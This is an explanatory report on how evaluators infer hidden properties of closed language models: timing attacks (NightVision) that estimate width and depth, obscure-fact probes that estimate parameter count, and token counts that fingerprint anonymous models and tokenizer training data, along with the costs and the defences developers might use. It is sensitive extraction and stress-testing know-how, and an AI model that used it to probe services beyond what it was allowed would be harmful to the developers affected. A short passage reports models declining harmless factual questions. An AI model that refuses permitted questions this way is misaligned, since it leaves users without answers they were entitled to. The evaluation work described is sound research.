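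Timing gives only the product of depth and width, so any error in the width estimate carries over to the depth estimate. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If an evaluator underestimated the width by 20%, at about 3,277, the same timings would imply 40 layers, which is 25% too many.

For the parameter count, Ellis and colleagues assume the target is built like one of Meta's Llama models. With their default proportions, the formula comes to:

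P ≈ 13 · L · d² + 2 · V · d

V is the size of the vocabulary. The 13 covers the weight matrices in each layer, and the last term covers the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. (A third term is small enough to ignore.) For Llama-3.1-8B the formula gives the correct figure of 8.03 billion parameters, but this is a weak test because the proportions come from a Llama model of that size. With the mistaken width and depth it gives 6.4 billion, which is 20% too low. Because the timings determine L · d, both terms are proportional to the estimated width, so an error in the width produces the same percentage error in the size.

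### How accurate the estimates are

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, after developing it on seven others. The models came from five families, with widths from 576 to 4,096 and 16 to 48 layers. The method found the width exactly for four models and came within 10% for 12. Its width estimates were off by 49% to 64% for some Llama, Granite and Qwen models.

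Ellis and colleagues report two sets of average errors, which look inconsistent at first:

| Property | Headline error | Error on larger models with every step estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 23% | about 40% |
| Depth | about 53% | about 25% |
| Parameter count | about 53% | about 65% |

The headline width error covers all 32 models, including small ones whose narrow widths are easier to find. The headline depth and size errors cover only models above 3 billion parameters and assume the evaluator already knows the true width. For the last column, the researchers used about 800 billion tokens per model and put the estimated width into the timing step, as a real evaluator would have to.

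Oddly, the depth estimate improves when the width estimate gets worse. Errors that cancel out could explain this. If the product of depth and width inferred from the timings is half its true value and the width estimate is 40% too low, dividing the product by that width gives a depth only 17% too low. The size estimate is then 70% too low. These figures are close to the reported averages, though Ellis and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

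If NightVision estimated that a model had 8 billion parameters and its error was the average 53%, the true count would be about 5 billion or 17 billion. Some results were much better, including errors of 16% for depth and 14% for size on Qwen2.5-7B. Below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%, probably because comparing tokens no longer dominates the running time of such small models.

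On mixture-of-experts models, the average width error was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that these models reveal their dimensions faster because each token passes through only a few experts. But none of the mixture-of-experts models they tested was wider than 2,048, while several of the others were 4,096 wide. This may explain much of the difference in error, so the 9% figure is weak evidence of how accurate the estimate would be for a large commercial mixture-of-experts model.

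### What it costs

Reaching an error of 30% or less took a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, nearly all of them used to estimate the width. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $2 for GPT-6 Sol, so 400 billion would cost about $40,000 on Luna or $800,000 on Sol. Output tokens would add roughly a tenth, since only one of the roughly 40 tokens in each request is output. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million for GPT-6 Astra, the same number would cost $4 million if Astra returned log probabilities.

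The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Processing 400 billion tokens would take 10 billion requests of 40 tokens each. An evaluator who sent 1,000 requests a second would need nearly four months.

Ellis and colleagues report that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues. This probably understates the gap, because they compared NightVision with a version of the older attack that reads the logit of every token in the vocabulary, when the attack needs only slightly more logits than the model's width. For two OLMo models with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 100,000, they report a ratio of 33. The ratio would be closer to 800 against an attack that reads only the logits it needs. Ellis and colleagues note that better prompts might reduce NightVision's cost.

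A thorough test campaign might give a model 1,000 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, for a total of 10 billion tokens. Finding the model's width would take 40 times as many tokens, consisting of random characters repeated up to a million times. Any developer that monitors its evaluators' traffic would notice this.

The timing step uses 10 million tokens, a thousandth of the campaign's total, and using more barely improves it. It would cost $100 at Astra's input price. Its few thousand long prompts would not look strange among tests that ask a model to work through long documents or large codebases. Evaluators may collect usable timings by accident if their software records when each request started and finished.

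### From a test server to a commercial service

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on models they ran themselves, not on a commercial service. They used a single graphics processor and sent one request at a time, with reasoning off. The largest model had 30 billion parameters and used only 3.4 billion of them for each token. They have not shown that either phase works on a model as large as those that leading developers now sell.

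Wider models need longer prompts before the formula holds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers' rule of thumb puts the point where comparisons between tokens start to dominate at about 16,000 tokens. Two Granite models could accept only 4,096 tokens and gave especially poor results. Length is less of a problem on GPT-6 Astra, which accepts about a million tokens. Some newer designs, however, don't follow the formula at all. In some layers of the Qwen 3.5 models, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. Their timings fell on a different line from the other models', so an evaluator who didn't know the design would misjudge the depth.

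Calibration is even harder. When Ellis and colleagues fitted the formula on one type of Nvidia processor and applied it to another, a single correction factor kept the average error at around 50%, but they calculated that factor by timing a whole set of models on both processors. An outside evaluator usually doesn't know what hardware a developer uses, how many chips share the work, or whether either has changed recently. OpenAI has also announced a mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 14 times faster than its standard service. If prefill sped up by a similar amount, an evaluator who calibrated on one service and measured on the other would get a meaningless depth estimate.

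Prompt caching and reasoning, both common in commercial services, would also interfere with timing measurements. Many services cache the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. NightVision's timing prompts repeat a fixed passage, so an evaluator would have to begin each one differently to make the model process the whole prompt. Reasoning adds a delay unrelated to prefill. If the interface reports the number of reasoning tokens, an evaluator could compare only replies with equal counts, but would have to discard many measurements.

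Mixture-of-experts models are harder to size because even perfect measurements of width and depth would not reveal how many experts a model has. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the true width and depth and the default proportions give 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the 3.4 billion it uses for each token but only about a tenth of its total of 30.5 billion. When they could, Ellis and colleagues took the proportions from each model's published design, which an evaluator can't do for a model whose design is secret. They also timed some mixture-of-experts models on a single processor, but not in deployments that spread the experts over many machines.

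Timing can still be useful when log probabilities are withheld. An evaluator who knows only the product of depth and width could guess each one from the usual ratio between them. Among the dense models in the study with at least 7 billion parameters, width was always between 102 and 128 times depth. That range would narrow the guess considerably for a model of conventional shape, but it would fail for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose width is 43 times its depth.

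Other researchers have mostly used timing to identify models or recover private text. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi and colleagues, 2025) identifies models from the gaps between successive tokens and from network traffic. This approach needs earlier measurements of every candidate, so it can't measure a new model. It could still help NightVision by showing which family a model belongs to, so that an evaluator could choose the right line for the timing formula. An attack from 2024 used the time saved by caching to recover what other users had typed. To estimate only a model's size, an evaluator can also ask it obscure factual questions, which requires neither log probabilities nor timing.

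### What batching, padding and delay would hide

Ellis and colleagues tested no defences, but their formula shows roughly what the obvious ones would do. NightVision relies on how quickly response time grows with prompt length, so adding a fixed delay to every reply would change only α and hide nothing.

Random delays make each measurement noisier, but averaging 100 requests, the number Ellis and colleagues used at each prompt length, cuts the noise to about a tenth. Batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together, makes the wait depend on other people's traffic. These waits also average out if they are unrelated to the length of the evaluator's prompt. Heavy and changing traffic would need more repetitions, which the small budget for timing easily allows.

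Padding holds each reply until a set time. If a service released replies only on the full second, prompts that took 1.2 and 1.9 seconds would look identical. The evaluator would lose precision but could still see that longer prompts take longer. To hide that trend completely, the developer would have to make every reply as slow as the one to the longest prompt allowed, which few customers would accept. The developer could instead mislead the evaluator by adding extra delay to long prompts. If the part of the delay that depends on length grew by 50%, the model would look 50% deeper than it is.

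Some safeguards disturb timing unintentionally. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 models may pause for several seconds mid-reply while classifiers check the text for misuse. These pauses would interfere more with methods that time the gaps between tokens than with NightVision, which requests only one token. Evaluators who test a reduced-safeguard model may not encounter them, and the model would then be easier to time than the version on sale.

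For tests that don't depend on speed, the developer can return the answers later. OpenAI already offers customers a discount of 30% for accepting replies within two hours, or 40% within eight, and delays that long would hide the few seconds that NightVision needs to measure. Delayed replies would suit a long list of separate questions but would be impractical for tests of agents, in which each step can't start until the previous one finishes. A task of 100 steps could take more than eight days at two hours a step.

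## Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

Developers can withhold log probabilities and blur response times, but customers still expect a model to answer questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimated the sizes of closed models from their text answers alone. Most of the questions are about obscure facts, such as the founding year of a small town. Among open models, the models' scores correlate fairly well with size. The estimate for any single closed model is much less reliable, because it depends on how the evaluator scores wrong answers and how readily the model says "I don't know".

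### From obscure facts to parameters

Li argues that a model can't work out an obscure fact from other facts, so it has to store the fact, which takes weights. A model that recalls a larger number of obscure facts should therefore have more weights.

The claim that models can't derive such facts mostly holds. Li's example is the founding year of a hacking contest at a Chinese university, which a model couldn't work out by reasoning. A model can narrow the range, but if an institution could date from any year between 1500 and 2025, the answer still carries about 9 bits of information. Guessing works better than this suggests, though. SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 362 million parameters, scored 18% on the most obscure questions, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5. The small model almost certainly reached that score through lucky guesses, such as naming a popular research field or a likely country.

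Li cites estimates that models store about 2 or 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, and the test covers almost none of that. Even at a generous 100 bits per answer, all 1,400 answers would fit into 70,000 parameters, so a perfect score by itself proves very little about the model's size. The method only works if the questions are a fair sample of everything the model learned in training.

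The link from recall to size is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that developers train on similar text. A few facts appear all over the web, most appear hardly anywhere, and larger models recall more of the rare ones. But how often a fact appears depends on the subject. The models recognised 44% of researchers in programming languages but only 18% of those in computer architecture, who had slightly more citations on average. Li suspects that tutorials and course materials explain the difference. If so, leaving such pages out of the training data would make a model look smaller.

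Better training methods could also bias the estimates. Small new models now match large old ones on reasoning tests, and if the same were true of facts, the method would overestimate the size of new models. Li checked this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, they rose by about 2 points a month. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), the main published criticism of the method, reran an earlier version of this check in several ways and also found no trend. Some drift is still possible. At 0.33 points a month, the top of Li's uncertainty range, models of the same size would look about 1.8 times bigger each year.

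### The questions and the fit

Li wrote or collected 200 questions for each of seven tiers of obscurity. Six reference models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered correctly.

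| Tier | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | Oslo |
| 3 | In what year was the Battle of Hastings? | 1066 |
| 5 | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 1810 |
| 7 | What does the Bolshaya Khopa river in Russia flow into? | The Soyana |

GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from publication records of computer scientists. To get full credit on a question about a scientist, the model has to name the person's field plus a paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the field earns half a point. Another model marks the answers. Li later removed 89 questions, mostly because they used names shared by several people or places, leaving 1,311. The final score is the average of the seven tier scores.

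Li then fitted a line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 · log₁₀(N) + 0.242

A is the score as a fraction and N is the parameter count in billions. Under this fit, a model with ten times as many parameters scores 15.9 percentage points higher. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in these models' scores (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2.

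These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Li dropped some models that refused too often or had lost recall in later training. The fit behind the release-date check, which used 100 open models, had an R squared of only 0.815, probably because it included some of these models. An evaluator testing a closed model can't be sure it isn't a similar outlier.

### Turning a score into a size

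To estimate the size of a closed model, the evaluator turns the formula around:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which makes the exponent about 3.67 and the size about 4.7 trillion parameters. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4%, which gives about 5.3 trillion. The scores differ by 0.8 points, or roughly ten questions. Since 10^(0.008/0.159) is 1.12, those ten extra correct answers raise the estimate by 12%, or about 600 billion parameters. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the two are the same model. If so, they are the same size, and the difference between the estimates is an error.

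A gain of 4.8 points doubles the estimate. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, and Li warns that the real uncertainty is wider at the upper end of the scale. The largest open model in the fit has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 assumes that the linear fit holds well beyond the data.

### How much the scoring matters

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the code and got 1.5 trillion after two corrections.

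One correction removed a floor on scores. Each wrong answer subtracted a full point, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. The code raised such scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly helped small models, which guess more. Sturb and LawrenceC found that models with under a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models above 500 billion only moved from 0.57 to 0.51. Removing the floor therefore made the line much steeper, so that a 10-point lead implied 2.3 times as many parameters instead of 4.8 times.

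Sturb and LawrenceC also removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong. One was about which country Cape Simpson is in. The answer key had Greenland, but there are capes of that name in Alaska and Antarctica too. They take the drop in the estimate for GPT-5.5 as a sign that the method is unreliable for closed models, and don't claim that 1.5 trillion parameters is its true size. They still think the underlying idea is sound. One reader objected that the scoring formula is arbitrary, and that removing the floor made the method worse at predicting the sizes of open models.

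Li replied under the post that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days. The reply listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under different scoring choices, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers, so no score can fall below zero and the floor has no effect. It also shows what happens if the penalty comes back, with the floor in place:

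| Score for a wrong answer | R squared | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 5.3 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 538 billion |
| −0.25 | 0.936 | 4.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 761 billion |
| −1 | 0.934 | 5.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| −2 | 0.920 | 5.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

With no penalty, GPT-4.1 looks four times as big as Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one point they look equal, and with two points Opus looks bigger. All four versions fit the open models about equally well, so an evaluator can't use the fit to choose between them. Li chose a penalty of zero because it leaves nothing to adjust, which is a good reason to trust that nobody tuned the result but doesn't make the result more accurate.

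### Models that decline to answer

The penalty matters so much because models differ in how often they guess. Under the revised scoring, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so a cautious model looks small. Anthropic's Claude Opus models show the effect clearly. The last three columns of this table cover only the fifth tier, and "declined" is whatever remains after right and wrong answers:

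| Model | Overall score | Estimated size | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 41% | 4% | 55% |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that Opus lost more than four-fifths of its parameters between versions 4.6 and 4.8. Li attributes the decline to refusals, and the table supports this, since nearly all the lost correct answers became refusals rather than mistakes. But a smaller model that refused questions it couldn't answer would produce the same pattern. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower limits.

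An open model gives better evidence because its size is public. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. With reasoning off, it declined to answer about 64% of the fifth-tier questions, and the formula gave an estimate of 181 billion parameters. With reasoning on, it declined very few, and the estimate rose to 2.2 trillion. The weights were the same both times, so at least in this case the model already had the knowledge it seemed to lack with reasoning off.

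Refusals can't explain every error. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but the formula gives 1.5 trillion, about 5.4 times the true figure. With reasoning off, Flash therefore looks eight times as big as Pro, when it is less than a fifth of the size. Comparisons can be badly wrong even between two models from the same developer.

An evaluator with a reduced-safeguard model would probably see less of this error than a customer would. This is an inference, since Li tested models as served to customers, and the difference would depend on what the developer removed. Li attributes the refusals to safety training, but the questions are harmless, and those about researchers invite the model to say if it doesn't know the person. If the developer has undone the training that made the model cautious in general, the model should guess more, and its estimated size should be closer to its true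 size. Switching off only a filter for dangerous topics would make little difference. Customers might also get around some of the caution by asking for a best guess, but Li lists this kind of prompting as an open question.

### Total parameters and active parameters

The facts a model knows are a better guide to its total size than to the number of parameters it uses for each token (its active parameters). Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. This is likely because different experts store different facts. A question about one town may use only a few experts, but a long list of questions uses many. The estimate for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, was 642 billion.

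Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the active parameter counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, so they vary too little to explain much. In the paper's first version, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. They still agree that a mixture-of-experts model recalls about as many facts as an ordinary model of the same total size.

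The method could complement NightVision, whose formula gave a figure close to the active parameter count for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Li's formula estimates that the same model has about 20 billion parameters, much nearer its total of 30.5 billion. An evaluator with both estimates could judge roughly what share of its weights a model uses for each token.

### Predicting the next word of famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also measures memory, but uses texts so famous that nearly every large model must have trained on them. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model is given a fragment of 4 to 24 words from a random place in a text and has to supply the next word. Nikolić tries each fragment with five differently worded prompts and counts it as correct if any of them produces the right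 word. Nikolić also tests the model on four obscure recent works to measure how well it predicts text it probably hasn't memorised.

This takes 123,000 prompts per model, or a few million tokens. Nikolić combines the resulting 444 measurements into a single index along the direction in which the models differ most, then uses a curve to convert the index into a size. On 19 dense models (ones that are not mixtures of experts) with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the R squared was 0.95, and every estimate was within a factor of two of the model's actual size when Nikolić left that model out of the fit. Li's formula gives only 22 billion parameters for one of these models, Hermes 3, which has 405 billion.

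For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić offers only a minimum size, which is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats, whichever is greater. The minimum was valid for all 16 open models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The estimate had to be halved because it can exceed a model's total size, although Nikolić argues that it shouldn't. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, the curve's estimate was 302 billion.

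For closed models, the two methods can give very different impressions:

| Model | Li's formula | Nikolić's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78 billion | 35 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 49 billion |

A minimum of 111 billion parameters is consistent with an estimate of 2.2 trillion, but the two methods rank GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders. They also give opposite results for whether Haiku grew or shrank between versions. Refusals probably explain this, since one of Nikolić's prompts tells the model to guess when unsure and all five call for a one-word answer.

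MiMo-V2-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, allows another check. Li treats its size as unknown, but Nikolić lists it at a trillion parameters. Its score of 63.5% on Li's questions implies about 300 billion parameters, with a 90% interval that ends just short of a trillion. Nikolić estimates a minimum of 111 billion.

Nikolić uses the famous-text method only on models that can run without reasoning, because reasoning would let a model work out the next word instead of recalling it. Customers can't run GPT-6 Astra without reasoning, so they can't use the method on it. The method would also underestimate a model's size if the developer had suppressed recall of famous books, perhaps for copyright reasons.

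### Price and speed

The older method estimates a closed model's size from its price and speed. To produce a token, a processor has to read the weights it uses from memory, so the model's speed limits how many weights it can use per token. Suppose a group of processors can read 20 trillion bytes a second and generates 100 tokens a second for a single user. It can read at most 200 billion bytes per token, which is 200 billion weights at one byte each. If the developer stores each weight in half a byte, the limit is 400 billion. Prices can give a similar estimate, but the evaluator has to guess the developer's profit margin.

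Li says estimates from speed and price are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware, how many users share it or how the developer stores the weights. Nikolić is similarly critical. For example, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 is both faster and more expensive than the standard service, so a naive estimate from speed would make the model look smaller, while one from price would make it look bigger. Speed and price are also much better for estimating active parameters than total parameters. Li accepts that estimates from factual questions have an even wider interval, but the two methods have different sources of error, so combining them might narrow the range. An unreleased model may have no public price.

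### What a developer would notice

Li's test would cost about 70 cents at GPT-6 Astra's input price if each of the 1,400 questions, with its instructions, takes about 50 tokens (70,000 in total). Li suggests that 200 questions, mostly from the third tier, would recover most of the signal. That may be true across models of all sizes, but the best closed models get nearly everything in that tier right, so an evaluator would need the fifth and sixth tiers to tell them apart.

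A developer monitoring its evaluators' queries would have trouble telling this method from an ordinary test of factual knowledge. The questions are short and harmless, and Li estimates that a new set would take a few hours of computing to produce, so searching for known questions wouldn't help much. Nikolić's prompts are easier to spot because there are many of them and they repeat the same fragments in different wordings.

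An evaluator may not need questions written specifically to estimate size. Across ten open models, published scores on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, correlated with model size, with an R squared of 0.904. Anyone who runs such a test to see how often a model makes things up also gets a rough estimate of its size.

Developers could distort the result more easily than they could block the test. Training a model to decline obscure questions would make it look smaller, but would also make it somewhat less useful. Teaching it many obscure facts would make it look bigger, and even a small model could hold them because the answers take up so little space. Access to web search would also inflate the score, so evaluators have to make sure that the model is answering from memory.

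## Identifying a tokenizer and what it says about training data

A model's tokenizer is easier to identify than its size, because most services charge by the token and report how many tokens each request used. Thirty requests of 300 tokens each are often enough to show whether an unknown model uses a known tokenizer, and would cost 9 cents at GPT-6 Astra's input price. Token counts reveal much less about the text the developer used to build the tokenizer. Researchers have estimated the make-up of that text accurately only when the developer published the full tokenizer.

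### Byte-pair encoding

Nearly all current language models use tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding. The developer takes a large sample of text and splits it into words, then bytes (an English letter is one byte). A program counts all pairs of neighbouring pieces, merges the most common pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

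Here are the first three merges for two samples of 11 words:

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | cat ×5, car ×4, bar ×2 | cat ×2, car ×4, bar ×5 |
| First merge | c + a (9 times) | a + r (9 times) |
| Second merge | ca + t (5 times) | b + ar (5 times) |
| Third merge | ca + r (4 times) | c + ar (4 times) |

In sample A, "c" comes before "a" nine times and "a" comes before "r" six times, so "c" and "a" merge first. Sample B has the same words in different proportions, so "a" and "r" merge first. The order of the merges therefore shows which strings were common in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from GPT-4o's tokenizer, whose 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is rare in prose but ends many lines of code.

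### What a query interface reveals

A user who sends the word "bar" would pay for three tokens with tokenizer A and one with tokenizer B. The word "car" is one token with either, so an evaluator can't use it to tell them apart. The evaluator needs strings that the candidate tokenizers split differently, such as long numbers, emoji or text in other alphabets.

Services often add hidden instructions to each request, which inflate the token count. Evaluators can correct for this by comparing the counts of two requests. In an example from *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026), "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" uses 2,018, so the extra word takes four.

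Replies can also show where the tokenizer splits text. Many services stream a reply in pieces as the model writes it, and if each piece is one token, the evaluator can see the boundaries directly. A service can hide them by sending several tokens at a time. If the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can also limit the reply to one token and ask the model to repeat a long word. The model then normally returns the word's first token.

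Some strings reveal which tokenizer a model uses because the model can't repeat them. Developers often train the tokenizer on different text from the model, so a string may be common enough in the tokenizer's sample to get its own token but almost absent from the model's training data. The model then learns little about the token and may answer with a different word or nonsense. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such under-trained tokens in every open model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

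They also found them in GPT-4o, including several that apparently came from Chinese advertising. One is 天天中彩票APP, roughly "win the lottery every day app". The phrase must have been frequent in the text OpenAI used for the tokenizer, and OpenAI probably filtered out most such advertising before training the model. But a token like this doesn't prove that a whole category of text was common. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model, to a single document that repeated one very long variable name.

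Under-trained tokens can also link a closed model to a known family. Mistral's "medium" model failed to repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models, which supported a suspicion that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2. Some strings that confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, which fits other evidence that Anthropic had changed the tokenizer. But the evaluator needs candidate strings, which usually come from a published tokenizer or an open model that uses the same tokenizer.

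### Naming anonymous models

Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on OpenRouter under a code name to see how it performs with real users. One called Pony Alpha appeared there on 6 February 2026. Two days later, davedean compared its token counts for 17 strings with those of four public tokenizers. These are some of the results:

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3 |
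|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Привет мир ("hello world") | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| indivisibility | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM's own control markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches out of 17 | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

GLM is the model family of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. The score of 16 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wrong tokenizers also matched on 10 or 11 strings. Most tokenizers split common English and code the same way. Only two strings, the number and the control markers, matched GLM-4 alone. davedean took the mismatch on the emoji as a sign that Zhipu had slightly updated its tokenizer.

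The counts suggested the model's family but not its version. davedean guessed GLM-5 because people expected Zhipu to release it that month. The model also called itself GLM in reply to certain prompts, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026). Five days after Pony Alpha appeared, Zhipu confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

Testers repeated the exercise in August 2026 with Ox Alpha, another anonymous model. The researcher Ben Davis sent 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and to GLM-5.3. *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* (李) reported that the token counts always differed by exactly 75, which suggests the same tokenizer with a different hidden wrapper. Two companies could have used the same tokenizer, but Ox Alpha also used exactly as many tokens as an earlier GLM model on four test videos. *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (AI普瑞斯, 2026)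 described a separate test with 11 probes, in which Ox Alpha matched GLM on all 11 and no other developer's model on more than four. The same article mentioned a rival theory that a tokenizer error pointed to Xiaomi. On 26 August, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash (ChinaTechNews, *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model*, 2026).

Models can also be identified without examining their tokenizers. In 2024, an error message from OpenAI's platform revealed that an anonymous model on a public comparison site was OpenAI's, as Willison (2024) noted in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*.

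### Why matching counts don't define a family

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether models from the same family always produce matching counts, as these successes might suggest. Chen compared 24 pairs of models on OpenRouter, 12 from the same family and 12 from different families, and sent each of 30 texts to both models in a pair three times, for a total of 4,320 calls. The texts included English, Chinese, code, emoji, web addresses and blank space.

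For each text, Chen subtracted one model's token count from the other's. The score is the share of texts with the most common difference. If the counts differ by 75 tokens on 27 of the 30 texts, for example, the score is 0.9. A hidden prompt would add the same number of tokens to every count, so a constant difference doesn't lower the score.

Chen used 12 pairs to set a threshold and kept the other 12 as a holdout set for a single final test. The threshold of 0.725 separated the first 12 pairs perfectly. The same threshold failed on two of the four same-family holdout pairs that could be scored.

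| Pair | Set | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 | Threshold-setting | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | Threshold-setting | 0.79 |
| Six pairs from different families | Threshold-setting | 0.27 to 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B | Holdout | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 and V4 Pro 0813 | Holdout | 0.43 |

Only six of the 12 holdout pairs produced enough data in all three repeats. In that half of the study, 189 requests failed, mostly because of rate limits, and 157 successful replies lacked a token count. Chen excluded the affected pairs instead of treating missing counts as mismatches. Among the remaining pairs, the threshold recognised two of the four same-family pairs (a sensitivity of 0.50) and rejected both different-family pairs (a specificity of 1.00). With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are very wide, at 0.15 to 0.85 for sensitivity and 0.34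 to 1.00 for specificity.

Chen concludes that a high score is good evidence that two models share a tokenization stack, meaning the tokenizer and the template that wraps each request. Models in the same family may not share one, because a developer can change the tokenizer or the template between two models with the same brand name, and the counts will stop matching. Chen couldn't tell whether the two failures were caused by a change in the tokenizer, the template, or something else, such as routing. The DeepSeek result is a particular problem for the method because the undated versions of the same two products had passed.

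Unrelated developers share tokenizers, so a match doesn't prove that two models belong to the same family. Microsoft's Phi-2 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and several open models from other groups use GPT-NeoX's. Models with matching token counts can also differ in design. GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 got a perfect score in Chen's study, but Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists 320 billion parameters for Flash and 744 billion for GLM-5.2, and most of Flash's layers use a different mechanism for comparing tokens.

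Chen's results also make it risky to rule out a developer based only on different token counts. In March 2026, many people thought that an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI benchmarks, doubted this because the model's token behaviour and architecture differed from those of DeepSeek's existing systems. Hunter Alpha turned out to be an early build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, as Xiaomi confirmed in The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. But the token evidence would have looked much the same if DeepSeek had given V4 a new tokenizer.

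A developer could block count-based methods by leaving token counts out of its replies, as happened with Google's Gemini models in Chen's study. It could also report false counts, which Chen's method would not detect. Either practice would make it harder for customers to check their bills.

### From merges to training data

Hayase and colleagues used the order of merges to estimate what mixture of text a tokenizer's developer had used. Suppose the sample contained only English and Spanish, and write α for the English share. These invented figures show how often three pairs of letters occur per 1,000 words:

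| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| th | 60 | 0 |
| de | 10 | 50 |
| in | 30 | 20 |

If "th" merged before "de", it must have been at least as common in the mixture:

60α ≥ 10α + 50(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 0.5. If "de" then merged before "in":

10α + 50(1 − α) ≥ 30α + 20(1 − α)

This gives α ≤ 0.6. Two merges have already narrowed the English share to between 50% and 60%.

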